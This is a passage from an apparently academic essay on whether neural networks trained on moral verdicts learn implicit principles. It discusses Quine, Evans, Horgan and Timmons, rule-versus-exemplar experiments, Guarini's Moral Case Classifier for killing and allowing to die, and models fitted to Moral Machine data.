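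Combinations are possible too. A network might place actions on one general scale of good and bad, based mainly on the tone of the description. It would then follow the wording in the first two rows and treat all the norms alike in the third.

Smolensky's view is the hardest to test because it is compatible with almost any single result. It does predict that every short rule will leave some errors, and that adding conditions will reduce them without eliminating them. Particularists predict something similar, but they attribute it to morality, while Smolensky expects it of intuitive skills in general. Testing the same network on a nonmoral task, such as forming past tenses, would help distinguish the two views. If short rules fail just as often on that task, we can learn little about morality from their failures in moral cases.

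The first row is also hard to set up, because new wording can change the action described. Fitzgerald gives the example of "throwing away children's clothes" and "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". The second phrase could describe the same act, but it also suggests that someone nearby needed the clothes. A network that condemns only the second may be responding to its tone or to a reason that the first phrase left out.

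## When a regularity in a network counts as a principle

People who disagree about whether a moral classifier has learned principles often disagree about what counts as having one. On the loosest view, the verdicts only need to fit the principle. Stricter views add that a single inner state must cause all the verdicts the principle covers, that the system's structure must embody the principle, or that a person must be able to state the principle briefly enough to use it.

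### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined Danish boys who learn English from two different grammar books. The books contain different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up speaking alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each set guides only the boys who studied it. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it, can state it, and behave as they do partly because of it.

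A moral classifier returns verdicts without reasons, so it can't state a rule, and on Quine's definition no moral rule guides it. Fitting a rule is too weak a standard for having learned one, since even a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed an intermediate notion, in which speakers implicitly follow one set of rules and not another that yields the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could ever show which set they follow.

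The same problem arises with moral verdicts, even in a small example. Suppose actions can have only four features: killing (K), revenge (R), self-defence (S) and saving lives (L). There are four training cases: killing alone is wrong, revenge alone is wrong, killing in self-defence is permissible, and killing that saves lives is permissible.

An additive learner could master these cases by giving each feature a fixed weight and permitting an action if the total is above zero:

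$$-2K - 2R + 3S + 3L.$$

A cancelling learner uses the same weights, except that self-defence removes the −2 for killing. A copying learner stores the four cases and gives a new case the verdict of the stored case that differs from it in the fewest features. All three learners fit the training cases, but their verdicts differ on two new ones.

| Case | Additive | Cancelling | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
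| K | wrong (−2) | wrong (−2) | wrong |
| R | wrong (−2) | wrong (−2) | wrong |
| K+S | permissible (+1) | permissible (+3) | permissible |
| K+L | permissible (+1) | permissible (+1) | permissible |
| K+R+S (new) | wrong (−1) | permissible (+1) | permissible |
| K+R+L (new) | wrong (−1) | wrong (−1) | permissible |

The new cases distinguish the learners only if we already know the weights. An additive learner with weights of 5 for self-defence and saving lives also fits the training cases. It gives both new cases a score of +1, so it permits them, as the copying learner does.

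These two learners disagree on one more case, revenge in self-defence without a killing, such as hitting an attacker partly to settle an old score. The additive learner with the larger weights scores it +3 and permits it. The copying learner condemns it because the nearest stored case is revenge alone. Yet the copying learner permits the same action with a killing added, which a learner with a contributory standard against killing could not do.

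More cases don't always distinguish the two learners, though. If the cancelling learner also has the larger weights, it agrees with the additive learner on all 16 combinations of the four features, because self-defence or saving lives now outweighs killing and revenge together. No verdict can then reveal that the additive learner still counts killing against an act of self-defence, while the cancelling learner doesn't.

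A researcher needs the scores before rounding to tell the additive learner from the cancelling one. With the original weights, adding a killing to an act of self-defence lowers the additive score from 3 to 1 but leaves the cancelling score at 3. Even the unrounded scores aren't conclusive, because a table of 16 stored scores could reproduce the additive learner's outputs exactly without containing anything about killing in general. Researchers have to examine the learner's internal workings to rule out such a table.

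Quine allowed that other behaviour, such as which inferences speakers accept, might provide evidence, but he didn't think it would help to ask the speakers. Two grammars might divide the sentence ABC differently, one into AB and C, the other into A and BC. If linguists don't know what would make one division the real one, a native speaker who answers them is answering a question the linguists themselves don't understand. Asking a language model which moral principle it follows has the same problem. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but King disagrees.

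### One inner state behind many verdicts

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to give implicit rules some content. He imagined a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker might learn the meaning of every sentence separately, while another learns the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, but the second speaker has, for each word, a single state that helps to explain how she understands all ten sentences containing it. Evans called this tacit knowledge of the word's meaning, since she may be unable to say what she knows. It would show in how she learns and forgets, because she could understand a new combination of familiar words at once, and an injury that destroyed her grasp of one word would affect all ten of its sentences together. Martin Davies later developed this into a requirement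 that the cases a rule covers share a causal explanation, and applied it to neural networks.

The additive learner meets the requirement. Its weight of −2 for killing affects every case that involves killing, and if a researcher sets the weight to zero, the scores of all those cases rise by 2. Deleting the entry for killing in self-defence from the table of stored scores affects no other case. The two systems have the same outputs, but only the additive learner has an inner state that amounts to a standard against killing.

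The copying learner shows that the requirement may be too easy to meet. All 16 of its verdicts fit the strange rule that an action is permissible if it is in self-defence or saves lives, unless it is an act of revenge that kills nobody. The exception covers three cases, and the copying learner permits all three if a researcher deletes the stored revenge case. The three verdicts therefore had a common cause, but it was a memory of a particular case rather than a rule about revenge without killing. Evans's defenders could require the inner state to represent the features in the rule, but they would then need an account of what a state represents, which the causal test doesn't supply.

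It is also hard to say what counts as one state in a network with hidden units. The effect of killing may pass through many units that also respond to other things, and Smolensky expected the pattern for a single concept to vary with context. The complete set of weights is a common cause of every verdict, but a state is informative only if it is much smaller than the network and mainly affects the cases that the rule covers. Both conditions are matters of degree, so some networks will be borderline.

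### Principles built into the structure

In a 1996 book on neural networks, Terry Horgan and John Tienson argued that a mind can use a great deal of information that never becomes conscious. In *The epistemic relevance of morphological content*, Horgan and Potrč define morphological content as information that is embodied in a system's lasting structure and taken into account automatically, without first becoming conscious. According to a 2012 symposium abstract from the Collège de France, this information must also help cause the resulting belief.

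In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, Horgan and Timmons apply the idea to ethics. They are responding to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people usually reach moral verdicts by emotional intuition, without relying on principles. In their proposal for a later book, *Illuminating Reasons*, they compare moral judgment to getting a joke. Someone who gets a joke has to appreciate a lot of background all at once. Very little of it comes to mind, but the person can answer questions about it straight afterwards.

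Their moral example is Nicholas, a professor who is leaving his office to finish an overdue article when he sees Tom, a struggling student, coming up the stairs. Tom hasn't noticed him. Nicholas hesitates for an instant, then goes back to help, although he has no obligation to. He knows that Tom needs a C to graduate, that a job depends on it, and that the editors could cope with a short delay, but he doesn't consciously review these facts. If asked later, he would say that a student's future matters more than a relatively unimportant commitment, all else equal, and that this principle explains his decision, even though he didn't state it to himself at the time.

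Horgan and Timmons don't think such principles are free of exceptions. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) makes a related argument that exceptionless principles probably can't capture all of morality, and that people can master morality without them. The argument is based on the frame problem, the puzzle of how a mind takes account of what is relevant without searching through everything it knows.

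A network's weights are the kind of lasting structure that the term "morphological" applies to, and Guarini borrows the term for his own network. He suggests that contributory standards are "morphologically implemented" in the way cases spread out across the network's similarity space.

Being stored in a network's weights doesn't show that a regularity is a principle, because everything the network has learned is stored there. A classifier that condemns any text containing the word "sneered" has that association in its weights, just as it might have a standard against cruelty. Requiring the stored information to cause the verdict doesn't exclude the association, because the association also causes verdicts.

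Something similar may be true of people. The philosopher Christian Miller finds Horgan and Timmons's account more plausible than Haidt's, but worries that it could support scepticism about whether we understand our own motives. He cites, among other research, a review of 48 studies of helping. In the studies that didn't plant actors among the participants, 50% of people helped when alone, compared with 22% in groups. Someone who held back in a group would probably not mention the group as a reason. If influences like this also work implicitly, Nicholas might sincerely name a principle that had little influence on his decision. His ability to answer questions afterwards shows that he has the principle available, but not that it led to his decision.

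### Principles short enough to use

Guarini requires a standard to be surveyable, which depends partly on the people who want to use it. The additive learner meets this requirement easily, since anyone can reason from four weights.

Nicholas's principle is harder to classify because of the words "all else equal". If they refer only to considerations that could outweigh a student's future, one can restate the principle as a contributory standard. But they might also cover conditions under which a student's future wouldn't count at all. If nobody could list those conditions, Nicholas would have no standard in Guarini's sense, even if the structure of his mind embodied a strong tendency to help.

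One objection is that the same network could have a surveyable standard for one researcher and none for another, because whether a standard is surveyable depends on the researcher's vocabulary. Guarini's own discussion of autonomy illustrates this. The cases "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no stated feature. Someone with the concept of autonomy can cover both with one standard, while someone without it needs a separate standard for each kind of violation, and the list may become too long to use.

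Guarini can accept that consequence, because he wants to know whether a standard could guide people's reasoning, which depends on their concepts. But it also means that if researchers fail to find a principle they can state briefly, they can't conclude that the network has none, because they may only lack a word for it.

The view that a network has learned an implicit principle requires both a surveyable standard that fits the network's verdicts and an inner state that makes them fit. Smolensky can accept that a standard fits nearly all the verdicts without accepting that there is such a state. A particularist can accept the inner state without a surveyable standard.

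### Experiments on rules and exemplars

Cognitive psychologists have long studied whether people sort things by rules or by resemblance to remembered examples, called exemplars. They vary what learners see in training, then test them on the same new item. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted this method for neural networks in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*.

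Suppose green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The test item is a green circle, and the training objects come in three versions.

| Version | Training objects | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
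| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

With partial exposure, a rule learner has seen feps of both shapes, so it ignores shape and goes by colour. An exemplar learner has no reason to prefer either answer, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax, its shape with one fep, and nothing with the other fep, the purple diamond. If a learner is less accurate with partial exposure than in the zero-shot version, it is relying on exemplars. The cue-conflict test separately measures whether the learner picks up colour or shape more easily.

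Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the test on simple artificial data. A model that could only give each feature a fixed weight lost no accuracy, while a method that works purely by similarity lost a lot. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones relied more on exemplars.

They then trained a small network to sort film reviews into positive and negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. The test reviews all contained the word and all had the same sentiment. When no training review contained "film", the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When the training set also included reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained "film", accuracy fell to 30.1%. The network could still have ignored the word without making more mistakes in training, but it treated it as a sign of the opposite sentiment.

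Image classifiers behaved similarly on photographs of faces. One network correctly identified blond men as male 60% of the time when its training set included blond people who weren't male, and 75% of the time when the researchers removed those pictures.

One could run the same test on a moral classifier by training it on harmful and harmless acts outside hospitals, then adding harmful acts inside hospitals to the training data. If it starts to condemn harmless acts in hospitals, it has used the setting as a cue.

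The results are good evidence that ordinary training often leaves a network dependent on irrelevant resemblances. They are weaker evidence against contributory standards, because Dasgupta and colleagues define a rule as a decision that uses as few features as possible. A judge who weighs 20 considerations, each always in the same direction, has 20 principles but uses many features. The networks were also small, and the one used on film reviews had 20 hidden units.

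Later experiments found networks that follow rules more cleanly. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The boy who is smiling has left" becomes "Has the boy who is smiling left?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Is the boy who smiling has left?" The training sentences fitted both rules, and every network learned them perfectly. On sentences where the rules give different results, the networks split into two groups, one for each rule. In a separate sorting task, networks split into three groups, two that each followed a rule and one that relied on a rougher shortcut. Moral classifiers that agree on every training case could likewise follow different rules on new cases.

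Researchers can also design a task in which judging by similarity must fail. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses a row of cells, each on or off. A cell's next value depends on whether an odd or even number of cells in its neighbourhood are on. With three cells, for example, 111 gives 1, while 110, 101 and 011 all give 0. If 111 never appears in training, a learner that copies the answer from the most similar patterns will get it wrong, because they all give 0. The paper proves that several standard similarity methods fail on its version of the task, but small transformers learned the answer for the missing pattern.

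This refutes the general claim that transformers can only compare new cases with old ones, but it doesn't show that they learn moral rules when trained on verdicts. The proof also applies only to similarity between the inputs as given. A network's hidden units can rearrange the inputs so that 111 lies close to other patterns with an odd number of 1s. Copying the answer from the nearest case then works, but only because the hidden units have already captured the rule. So a moral classifier may have learned implicit principles even if its verdicts follow nearness in its similarity space.

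The evidence on how language models learn grammar is less settled. GPT-J's choices between the suffixes "-ness" and "-ity" seemed to depend on analogy, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from such findings that language models generalise mainly by analogy with stored examples. Two studies from 2026 that followed models during training suggest otherwise.

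In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a model learned an artificial language in which only one subgroup of a word category ever followed certain strings. Early in training, the model rated some words from the category's other subgroups as more likely to follow those strings than some words it had seen there. It never made this mistake with words from other categories. So it had learned which category belonged in that position before the finer restriction, much as children who say "goed" have learned the general pattern but not its exceptions.

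*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) compared GPT-2, an older language model, with a simple exemplar model as both learned classes of verbs, such as those that take "to" and a recipient. The exemplar model represents each verb by counts of the words that occur near it. In this model, the distance between verbs of the same class rose at first, because each verb's counts reflected the peculiarities of the few sentences seen so far, and then fell as the data grew. GPT-2 showed no such rise and fall, and it kept verbs of different classes further apart than verbs of the same class.

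*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) challenges this kind of inference because it finds that pure exemplar models can mimic learners that acquire the abstract pattern first. If that is right, GPT-2's learning curve is evidence against the exemplar model it was compared with, but not against exemplar models in general. Researchers would have to build the stronger exemplar models and compare GPT-2 with those, or identify the inner states that produce GPT-2's answers and see what happens when they change those states.

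## Guarini's network for killing and allowing to die

Guarini's networks are small enough that a researcher can examine the hidden state behind every verdict. He began building them around 2005 to test Dancy's suggestion that a network could learn right from wrong without principles. He came to think that contributory standards better describe what his main network learned than the stronger forms of holism do.

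### Early networks and contrast cases

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early network that Guarini trained on only 22 cases. For example, a killing that saved innocent lives was labeled "permissible", and a killing that made Jack a lot of money was given the opposite label. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases, but it could become biased for or against men or women if the training set didn't match each case about Jack with the same case about Jill. These cases contain almost no morally irrelevant detail besides who does the killing, yet the network could still pick that up as a cue.

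The network also couldn't give reasons for its verdicts, which Guarini thought a fuller artificial moral agent would need to do. In a 2006 paper he turned to how verdicts change when a case gains new details. He used contrast cases, pairs of similar cases with one outstanding difference. If killing for money and killing in self-defence get different verdicts, for example, the motive must have made the difference. *Moral Artifacts* reports Guarini's conclusion that contributory standards explain such revisions intuitively, while the view that principles play no part in moral judgment doesn't.

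However, a contrast case only shows what mattered in one pair. A particularist can agree that the motive mattered there but deny that it matters in the same way in the next pair. To find out whether a feature consistently counts for or against an action, Guarini needed more cases and a way to compare them inside the network.

### The Moral Case Classifier

In his 2013 article *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, Guarini analyses a larger network, the Moral Case Classifier. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, plus 24 context units that serve as a working memory. He couldn't get it to train reliably with fewer hidden units.

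Each case names an agent (Jack or Jill), an action (killing or allowing to die) and the person who dies. Motives and consequences may follow, from a stock of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase it copies the values of its hidden units to the context units, which feed them back when the next phrase arrives. In symbols,

$$h^{(t)} = f\left(W x^{(t)} + U h^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad y^{(t)} = g\left(v \cdot h^{(t)}\right),$$

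where $x^{(t)}$ is the list of eight numbers for phrase $t$, $h^{(t)}$ is the hidden state after that phrase, and $W$, $U$ and $v$ are weights. The hidden state after the last phrase therefore reflects the whole case, and it gives the case its place in the similarity space.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Every training case had at least one motive or consequence, but some test cases had neither.

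Guarini compared two ways of training. In what he calls straight training, the target output is 0 until the case is complete, then 1 or −1. In subcase training, the target after each phrase is the verdict on the case so far. Some networks learned only with subcase training, and those that could learn either way always learned faster with it.

One likely reason is that straight training can set contradictory targets for the same words. "Jill kills Jack to make money" is a complete case with a target of −1. If a longer case starts with the same words and adds that many innocents suffer, straight training sets the target after those words to 0. The network's input up to that point is identical in both cases, whether or not another phrase follows. Subcase training sets the target there to −1 in both cases.

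Subcase training also gives the network more information than a single verdict per case. If the target changes when a phrase arrives, the change shows which way that phrase counts. People who learn from examples rarely get a verdict after every clause, so subcase training may make contributory standards easier to learn.

### Measuring which cases are alike

The hidden states have 24 dimensions, too many to draw directly, so Guarini used principal component analysis. This rotates the space so that the first axis follows the direction in which the cases differ most. Each later axis follows the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to all the earlier ones. He then drew each of the 326 cases as a cone whose location, width, height, tilt and colours represent the case's values on the first 14 axes.

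The first component separated the verdicts completely, with permissible cases to the left of zero and impermissible ones to the right. But a network that had learned arbitrary labels might well show the same split. The output depends on a weighted sum of the hidden values, so a network that gets every verdict right must put the two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Training also tends to push the groups apart.

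The order of the cases within each group is more informative. Guarini found that cases generally lay further to the right the more they involved factors such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents, and further to the left the more they involved factors such as self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering. The network arranged them this way as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being given labels for which cases were alike.

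To measure how close a case lies to a whole group, he used Mahalanobis distance. Straight-line distance to the centre of a group ignores the group's shape. Mahalanobis distance counts a gap as large if it runs in a direction in which members of the group hardly vary. If the axes vary independently within the group, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(x_k - \mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the group's average on axis $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group spreads along that axis. The full formula also corrects for axes that vary together.

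In a made-up example with two axes, the first axis separates the verdicts, as in Guarini's network, and the case to be placed lies at (1, 2).

| Group | Centre | Spread on each axis | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | (−3, 2) | 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Impermissible | (4, 0) | 1 and 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 |

The case is to the right of zero, so it counts as impermissible, and it is also nearer to the impermissible group in straight-line distance. But impermissible cases barely vary on the second axis, so a value of 2 is very unusual among them. By Mahalanobis distance, the case is nearer to the permissible group.

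### An impermissible killing among the permissible cases

Guarini found a case like this in his network, among cases he had modelled on a well-known argument about abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Thomson asked readers to imagine that music lovers have kidnapped them and connected them to a famous violinist, who needs their kidneys for nine months. Anyone who disconnects sooner lets the violinist die. Thomson thought this similar to pregnancy after rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. She concluded that if disconnecting the violinist is permissible, so is abortion after rape, even if the fetus is a person.

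Some people accept disconnecting the violinist but reject abortion, because they think disconnecting him only allows him to die while abortion kills. Guarini takes no side on abortion, but he gave the network labels that match these views. He labeled allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible.

In the case Guarini examined, which he describes in a companion chapter, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classed this as impermissible, as it was trained to do, and the case lay on the impermissible side of the first component. But by Mahalanobis distance it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

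Guarini tested the parts of the case separately to find out what each contributed. He had never trained the network directly on bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill", but it classed them as impermissible. He then tested a case where Jill does something unspecified to Jack and is freed from an imposed burden, replacing the verb with a list of numbers the network had never received. The network classed this case as permissible. Guarini infers that in this network killing counts against an action, escaping the burden counts in favour, and the killing outweighs the escape in the final verdict.

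An ultra holist could object that the two features count separately when they occur apart, but that killing to escape a burden counts as an indivisible whole. Guarini replies that this would leave the arrangement of the cases unexplained, because the features have separate effects on where a case lies. Cases with a killing reliably lie further to the right than similar cases without one, and adding freedom from a burden moves a case to the left. On the fifth component, permissible cases score high if someone escapes a burden or if many innocent lives are saved, and higher still if both happen.

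Guarini also considers whether the number of cases of each kind could explain the result. Killing to escape a burden appears in 4 training cases and 33 test cases, all impermissible. Allowing someone to die to escape a burden also appears in 4 training cases and 33 test cases, all permissible. So the network can't have learned that escaping a burden counts in favour simply because most such cases were permissible.

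The balanced counts rule out less than they seem to, because equal numbers can be unequal shares. Suppose 110 of the 326 cases were permissible and 216 impermissible. The 37 cases of escaping a burden in each group would then make up 34% of the permissible cases but 17% of the impermissible ones. Escaping a burden would be twice as common among permissible cases, which could lead the network to classify the killing as permissible. This doesn't help the ultra holist, because it still treats escaping a burden as a feature with its own influence.

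### Whether the weights change between layers

The network classed the killing as impermissible but placed it near the permissible cases. Guarini explains this by distinguishing the two sets of weights. In the weights that produce the hidden states, killing counts against an action and escaping a burden counts in its favour, with the escape counting for more. In the weights from the hidden units to the output, killing still counts against the action and escaping a burden still counts in its favour, but killing counts for more.

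The made-up example above shows that the same mismatch can arise more simply, from measuring the same points in two ways. The output there depends only on the first axis, where the case is on the impermissible side. Mahalanobis distance also takes account of the second axis, where the case resembles the permissible ones. The hidden layer doesn't return a verdict of its own, so the output layer has no earlier weighing to reverse.

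In the real network too, replacing allowing to die with killing moves the hidden state, but only the part of the movement along $v$ can affect the output. The rest can still bring the case closer to one group or the other. Guarini is right that the output weights emphasise some features more than overall distance does. But a Mahalanobis distance can't establish that escaping a burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, because the distance also depends on the shapes of the two groups.

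Guarini answers the charge that his choice of measure was arbitrary by saying that Mahalanobis distance suits many kinds of distribution and that he isn't committed to it. He knew of no research on which measure best fits people's own judgments of moral similarity. He also argues that contributory standards are compatible with many measures, so changing the measure would do little harm to his main argument. That seems correct for the directions, since the evidence for them comes from the order of the cases and the tests of separate features. The mismatch is more sensitive to the choice of measure. If another measure put the killing nearer to the impermissible cases, there would be no mismatch for a change of weights to explain.

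The case may also exaggerate the effect, because it combines one feature that counts against the action with three that concern Jill's freedom, a motive and two consequences. A killing with only the motive might lie elsewhere.

### Testing the directions

The blank-verb test requires a neutral blank, but a list of numbers the network has never received may not be neutral. The network multiplies the blank by the same weights as any other phrase, so the blank has some effect on the hidden state. If that effect resembled the effect of "allows to die", the network would output "permissible" for that reason, because it had learned to permit allowing someone to die to escape a burden. Repeating the test with several hundred different blanks would show how much the result depends on the one Guarini chose.

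A more thorough test would cover every possible case. A case can include or omit each of the 14 motives and consequences, and there are two possible actions and two ways to assign the roles to Jack and Jill. Ignoring the order of the phrases, this makes 65,536 descriptions, or 32,768 pairs that differ only in whether the agent kills or allows to die. A computer could run them all very quickly. If killing gave the lower output in every pair, the network would have a contributory standard that counts killing more heavily against an action than allowing to die. If there were exceptions, we could check whether a short list of disablers covers them. Guarini says his pattern holds "in general", which fits a default reason as well as a standard.

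Even a perfect result would not show where the standard came from. Someone could label the cases by adding −3 for killing, −1 for allowing to die and +2 for escaping an imposed burden, then calling negative totals impermissible and positive totals permissible. Killing to escape a burden totals −1, and allowing someone to die for the same reason totals +1. Killing alone is impermissible at −3, and escaping a burden, with no action specified, is permissible at +2. These four sums reproduce every verdict that Guarini's argument uses. If he chose his labels by weighing features in roughly this way, even without writing down any numbers, the labels already contained the contributory standards that he later found in the network.

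Such labels would make the finding likely but wouldn't guarantee it. They record only whether each sum is above or below zero, and a network with several hundred weights can fit 59 verdicts in many ways, such as by treating particular combinations as special cases. The network still seems to have learned a direction for each feature. This is evidence about what training extracts from verdicts, but it doesn't show that a network would find constant directions in verdicts that lack them.

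One could check this by training another network on the same 326 descriptions with different labels, so that, for example, escaping a burden counts in favour when the agent allows someone to die but against when the agent kills. If the same analysis showed this reversal, the constant directions in the original network would reflect what it had learned. If the analysis still seemed to find a constant direction, the constancy would come from the method.

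Dancy claimed only that a network could learn to judge without principles, so a network that learns contributory standards from labels that fit them is not a counterexample. Guarini's argument against the stronger forms of holism relies more on his general claim that similarity between cases depends on what their parts contribute, and the network illustrates that claim.

### Ready-made features and a small network

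The coding supplies the morally relevant features, such as that someone killed someone else or that the burden was imposed, so the network never has to infer them from a description of events. The test cases mostly recombine phrases from a fixed stock, so success on them shows that the network can combine familiar considerations, a much weaker ability than recognising them in a new situation.

Guarini accepts this limitation. He suggests that a separate system might extract further features from a description and pass them to the classifier. But the classifier couldn't use a feature that was missing from its training, such as a violation of autonomy. It would have to retrain on redescribed versions of the old cases, which takes time. A person who acquires a new concept, by contrast, may suddenly see many old cases differently. Retraining on just a few new cases might be fast enough, though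 he is very doubtful. He also notes that how we classify a case might itself affect whether we think autonomy is at stake in it.

The network's small size is a further limitation. Guarini calls it crude and toy-like, does not claim that its 57 units are biologically realistic, and would not be surprised if more complex systems worked differently. People may have several similarity spaces, each mixing moral matters with legal and conventional ones. He defends simple models as precise enough to criticise, unlike vague talk of moral sensitivity. This defence is fair, since most of the objections above can be tested by experiments on his network. One of the first should be to repeat the analysis on networks with different starting weights, because the past-tense networks that agreed on familiar verbs often differed on new ones.

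Presenting a case phrase by phrase raises another problem, since the order of the phrases may affect the verdict. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compares two moral classifiers, only one of which is subject to order effects. That classifier had advantages in learning and coped better with noise, so order effects may be a side effect of a useful design. They still complicate any claim about what a feature contributes, because the contribution could depend on whether the feature comes first or last, which is morally irrelevant.

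Guarini also says that some features in his network may amplify or attenuate others, but that he hadn't yet done enough analysis to tell, so it is unclear which kind of contributory standard the network has. The amounts he describes change between layers, not between cases, so killing could still add the same fixed amount to the output in every case, as the strong conception requires.

### Implicit and explicit reasons

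Some people who think that abortion after rape is wrong change their minds when they hear about the violinist. They had classed the two cases differently and were surprised by the similarity. Guarini uses his network to suggest how this could happen. A person's quick verdicts may separate two cases that lie close together in the similarity space behind those verdicts.

Guarini distinguishes the space of implicit reasons, which are the contributions that features make to fast, unreflective classification, from the space of explicit reasons, which are the considerations that people state and argue about. The Moral Case Classifier has only implicit reasons, because it can't represent a standard to itself or offer one to anyone else. If a second system inferred from the classifier's hidden states that killing counts against an action, the standard would become explicit.

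That second system could make mistakes. Guarini explains the surprise by saying that a person who tries to state why they object to abortion can similarly misdescribe what their own verdicts depend on, and that an example like Thomson's may reveal the mistake.

A person can permit disconnecting the violinist and condemn abortion after rape without contradiction. But according to Guarini, a person who admits that the cases are morally similar and still treats them differently owes an explanation of the difference. The distinction between killing and allowing to die is an obvious candidate, and someone who thinks it important enough can keep both verdicts. Without such a difference to point to, they have to revise one of the verdicts.

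People can do this kind of checking only on a small scale. With 100 cases, there are about a million possible comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Nobody could consciously go through them all, so Guarini holds that people sense that two cases are alike through unreflective processing, then use reflection to argue about what follows from the likeness.

One person may conclude from the violinist case that abortion is permissible, while another may start from the view that abortion is wrong and conclude that disconnecting the violinist is wrong too. Critics of similarity spaces object that the distance between two cases is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why someone argues from one case to the other and not the reverse. Guarini replies that the distances and the verdicts together might explain this. If a person classes a case as impermissible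 although it lies closer to permissible cases than to impermissible ones, the verdict on that case is more likely to change.

His network only partly supports this proposal. He measured how far the killing lay from the centre of all the permissible cases, which include killings in self-defence and have little to do with Thomson's violinist case. To model her argument, he would have to compare the killing with a case that differs only in that Jill allows Jack to die. The proposal also implies that opponents of abortion who see abortion after rape as more similar to permissible actions should be more likely to change their verdict when they hear the violinist argument. Researchers could test this by asking opponents to rate the similarity of many pairs of cases before presenting the argument.

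## Restating a trained network's verdicts as principles

Guarini knew which moral features his network could draw on, because he had coded them himself. When a network learns from millions of other people's verdicts, nobody knows in advance what those verdicts depend on. Researchers can still write a short list of principles, check how well it predicts the verdicts, and add to it wherever it fails. Even if the list ends up predicting the verdicts as well as the network does, that alone does not show that the network has learned those principles.

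### The Moral Machine network

The largest attempt of this kind uses data from the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. Each dilemma shows a car that can stay on course or swerve, and the player decides who dies. Players in more than 200 countries made about forty million choices. There are 20 types of character, including a girl, a male doctor, a criminal and a dog. Players choose between two groups rather than judge a single action, but their choices, like verdicts, come without reasons.

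Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used 12.5 million choices in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to predict which group a player would save. Its 42 inputs encode the characters on each side, the car's side and the crossing signal, so its input features are predefined, like those of Guarini's network.

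They also fitted a choice model, a formula that predicts decisions from the value of each option. The value of saving a side is

$$v = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m,$$

where $l_i$ is 1 if character type $i$ is on that side and $u_i$ is that character's weight. Similarly, $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the side, and $\lambda_m$ is the strength of the principle. The predicted chance of saving the left side is

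$$\frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}.$$

If the left side's value is higher by 1, for example, the model expects 73% of players to save it.

The model began with two principles: a penalty for a side the car must swerve to save and a penalty for a side crossing illegally. Both are contributory standards on the strong conception, because each counts by the same amount in every dilemma. The table gives accuracies on choices the researchers kept out of training.

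| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, one for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| Separate weights and two principles | 76.3% |
| The same with six further features | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

Agrawal and colleagues found the six further features by comparing the two kinds of model. They looked for dilemmas that the network predicted much better than the choice model did, and sorted them into groups by hand. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. Players saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted only 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally exceeded the difference between the values it assigned to the woman and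 the cat. The researchers therefore added a feature that marks any choice between humans and animals. They added another for choices between old and young after finding a separate group of errors.

The game's designers had built many of its dilemmas around six contrasts, including these two. The others were more or fewer lives, male or female, fat or fit, and high or low status. Agrawal and colleagues added all six as new features, two suggested by the network's successes and four taken from the game's design.

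With these features, how much a character counts depends on who is on the other side of the road, so the gain in accuracy came from relaxing the strong conception.

### Whether the network has the added principles

Agrawal and colleagues also gave the six features to the network as extra inputs. This helped when the training set was small, but with a large one the network did equally well without them. The researchers concluded that the network constructs the features itself once it has enough data.

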